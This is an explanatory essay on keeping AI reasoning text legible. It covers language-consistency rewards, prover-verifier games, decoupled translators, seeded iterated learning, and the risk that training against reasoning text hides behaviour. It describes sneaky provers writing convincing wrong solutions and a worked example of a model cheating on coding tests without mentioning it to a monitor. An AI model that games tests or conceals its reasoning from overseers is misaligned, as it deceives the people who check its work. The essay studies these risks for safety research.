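A 1,000-word text with 50 words in Chinese scores 0.95, while one entirely in English scores 1. The length penalty in the earlier examples, 0.0001 per token, subtracts the same 0.05 for 500 tokens.

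This reward doesn't depend on whether the words make sense. o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" is entirely in English, so it would receive the full reward.

DeepSeek-AI tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model kept to one language when trained with the reward, whereas it mixed languages more and more as training went on without it. With the reward, math scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower. The company accepted this loss because people prefer the more readable text.

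Text can mix languages without losing its meaning. Bilingual people mix languages constantly, which linguists call code-switching. In a 1980 study of Puerto Ricans in New York, Shana Poplack found that speakers mostly switched at points where the grammar of both languages allowed it, and that the most fluent bilinguals often switched in the middle of a sentence. Sullivan and Koller cite this work and leave open to what extent language mixing counts as drift.

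The small loss in coding performance came from removing language mixing, which a bilingual reader or a translation program might have handled anyway. We can infer little from it about how much performance would be lost by preventing shifts in word meaning, which no dictionary can resolve. However, a steady increase in mixing during training could be a sign that other parts of the language are changing too.

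### Rewards for being understood

A developer can reward a model for writing text that another reader understands, instead of fixing the wording. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried such a reward at OpenAI with grade-school math problems.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes training a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones. This is good evidence that training on answers alone can make text harder for people to read, even when the reward doesn't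 favor brevity.

The remedy was a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A large model, the prover, was either helpful, writing correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or sneaky, writing wrong ones that also convinced it. The researchers then trained a new verifier on examples that included the sneaky prover's latest solutions, and repeated the process.

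The reward compares each attempt with the average verifier score for that question. Here are four invented attempts with an average score of 1:

| Attempt | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 3 | +2 | −2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore gets no more reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing than for a wrong one. This strongly encourages clear solutions, but it also discourages correct solutions that are hard to explain.

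By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. But the training achieved only about half the accuracy gain that came from rewarding correct answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The solutions also became more explicit. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model gave two short lines of arithmetic. After five rounds, the prover's solution was several times as long because it stated whose age it would calculate and repeated the relevant fact before doing the arithmetic.

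The results depended on the size of the verifier, which acts as the reader. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read. So when a model writes text, the model itself or a copy of it is probably a poor substitute for an outside reader. The researchers were surprised that text written for a small model also suited people.

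Clear text can still mislead. In the same age problem, a sneaky solution multiplied 3 by 5 instead of by 3, making Shawna 15, then correctly multiplied 15 by 5 to make her father 75. Every sentence is easy to read despite the error. Over the rounds, such mistakes became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

### Letting a second model explain

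Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might overstate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write legibly, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to persuade the verifier. They suggested separating the two tasks.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, did this with smaller models. One model, the solver, learned only to get the right answer. A second, the translator, then rewrote its solution for the verifier without changing the answer. These are the accuracies on a set of grade-school problems:

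| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. When the solver was wrong, a convincing translation lowered the translator's reward, so training didn't encourage it to defend mistakes. The legibility tax almost vanished, though Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They also note that the single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before starting its proof.

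A translation can be clear without reflecting what the solver did. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it has the same answer as the solver's text. If the solver guessed and the translator found a valid proof, the pair would earn full credit, and a reader of the translation would not learn about the guess. Such a translation may be enough to check the answer, but someone looking for signs of bad intent still has to read the solver's own text.

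Another approach works directly on that text. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of the way through and has a second model finish it. The first model gets an extra reward if the second reaches the correct answer. This resembles the impatient listener in Rita and colleagues' experiment, since both favor putting useful content early.

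A model could exploit such a reward by stating its answer early and explaining nothing. To detect this, Roytburg and colleagues use a second measure. They record where in the text a weaker model first gets each problem right, and check whether these points are spread out or bunched together. They also found that openly available reward models, which developers use to score text, don't reliably give higher scores to reasoning that helps weaker models. A developer who wants such reasoning would probably have to reward the weaker model's success directly.

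### Starting again with a new learner

Learners put a different pressure on a language, since they may fail to pick up its oddities. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* builds this into training:

1. Copy the current model, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher by reward for a while.
3. Have the teacher write a set of messages.
4. Briefly train the student to imitate them, then start again with that student.

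The researchers tested the method in the game where agents translate French into German by way of English. Before joint training, the agents scored 29.4 for English and 15.7 for German.

| Training | Change in German score | Change in English score |
|---|---|---|
| First agent frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
| Reward alone | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Reward plus strong imitation of human translations | +9.0 | About +1 |
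| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | About 0 |

With human translations, the researchers had to choose between better German and better English. Seeded iterated learning gave the best German in the table and also preserved the English.

The imitation step seems to have protected the language. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with reward alone, the English score immediately began to fall while the German kept improving. A language apparently needs new learners throughout training, not just one restart.

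The learners must also be imperfect. In a simpler game, the protection weakened when the student trained for too long on the teacher's exact probabilities. This fits the learning bottleneck in human languages, and it suggests that the protection may be weaker in large models, which can memorize a great deal. The method made the English more fluent but no more accurate as a description of the pictures.

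In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report that seeded iterated learning can leave a model less able to predict human text. Training that imitates human translations can instead collapse late in a run. They combined the two methods to reduce both weaknesses.

DeepSeek-AI did something similar when it built R1, starting with thousands of readable examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that these included texts by R1-Zero that people had filtered and corrected. After a round of reinforcement learning, the developers selected good outputs and used them to train a fresh copy of the original model instead of continuing with the one they had. The copy could learn only from the selected texts, so any odd habit the selection removed would have to develop again.

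The reasoning text could still drift after the restart, because DeepSeek-AI followed it with more reinforcement learning, and Jose's disputed legibility scores for R1 were barely better than those for R1-Zero.

### Rewarding the look of reasoning

Some researchers object to putting any reward on reasoning text, because a model may learn to look good instead of behaving well. Suppose a model can pass a coding test by cheating, and a monitor deducts a point whenever the reasoning text mentions it:

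| What the model does | Reward for passing | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training would favor a model that cheats without mentioning it, and the reasoning text would become a worse guide to the model's behavior without becoming harder to read. Kirchner and colleagues give a similar warning, and prefer translating reasoning text to training it directly to be legible.

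Whether a reward teaches a model to hide information depends on what the reward measures. DeepSeek's language reward gives the model no reason to leave out "I will edit the test file", because that sentence is as English as any other. A reward for convincing a verifier is riskier, because an honest remark such as "I'm not sure about this step" might lower the verifier's score, and the model would then learn to hide its doubts. A reward for another model's success at finishing the problem is probably safer, since a warning about a doubtful step could help that model.

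A model that could control its reasoning text might also disguise its reasoning without being trained to. OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. Their reasoning text often mentioned that it was breaking the instruction, and then continued to break it.

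Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell by more than a factor of ten in one small model during reinforcement learning on math. That makes sense if the reward covers only the answer, because nothing then preserves the model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning. These results also suggest that telling a model to reason in Simplified Technical English would achieve little without training.

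The result is less reassuring now, because Claude Mythos 5 complied 64 percent of the time in the UK AI Security Institute's test of similar instructions. The tests differ, but low control isn't a fixed property of reasoning models. OpenAI also notes that direct training pressure could damage monitoring even if models have little deliberate control, and says it won't apply such pressure to the reasoning text of its most advanced models.

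### Anthropic's accidental exposure

Keeping that pressure out is difficult. In about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error gave the reward system access to the reasoning text. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites this figure from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes near the end of its training.

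Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the larger problem. At a rate of 8 percent, a sample of that size would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. Another check is to change only the reasoning text and test whether the reward changes.

Because of this exposure, Claude is no longer a clear example of a model whose reasoning stays readable by default. A grader that rewards clear, polite replies might also have rewarded clear, polite reasoning whenever it had access to both.

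A Redwood Research author doubts that the accidents were the main influence on how much Claude reveals in its reasoning, and suspects that training on replies also shapes the reasoning because Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between the two. Later models could inherit this effect if their training starts with examples from earlier ones.

Anthropic may be able to find out how much the exposure mattered. According to a statement quoted in a comment on Redwood's post, the error affected only computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and math environments. If exposure kept the text readable, reasoning in those areas should have stayed closer to ordinary English during training than reasoning about software. Habits that spread from one area to another would shrink this difference, so a small one would be hard to interpret.

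### How much readability has to cost

Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift also limits reward. But a model also drifts when it gives more correct answers in the same plain words, so the theorem doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable must reduce performance. They think the theorem may explain the slight drop in performance that DeepSeek-AI measured, but the drop could equally come from the particular reward or model DeepSeek-AI used.

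The measured costs vary so much that they can't reflect a single fixed price:

| Measure | Result with it | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's language reward | Similar in math, slightly lower in coding | – |
| Kirchner and colleagues' game | About 60% correct | About 80% correct |
| Kim and Lee's separate translator | 56.9% correct | 57.0% correct |
| Seeded iterated learning | German score of 28.3 | German score of 27.0 |

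The measures with the smallest drawbacks also do less than they seem to. The translator leaves the solver's own reasoning unchanged, and DeepSeek's reward depends only on which language each word belongs to. Seeded iterated learning did preserve the language the agents actually used and improved their task score, but the experiments used small networks that translated captions. The large performance loss in the prover-verifier game came from a demanding reward and from making one text serve two purposes.

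Some of the disadvantage of readable reasoning may be extra length rather than lost accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues found only a modest negative correlation (−0.39) between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helped weaker models. But the most helpful reasoning, from Kimi-K2-Thinking, was also long, and a developer who pays for every token might find that expensive even if accuracy didn't fall.

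None of these experiments measures how much accuracy a leading model would lose, or how many more tokens it would use, if its own reasoning were kept readable on very hard problems. A developer could train several copies of such a model with different amounts of reward for another reader's success, then record their accuracy, their token use and how often people could follow the reasoning. It would be especially useful to know how much performance is lost with the first small improvement in readability. If most of the text becomes readable with a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy, a theorem about the last bit of reward is not a reason to give up on keeping the text readable.
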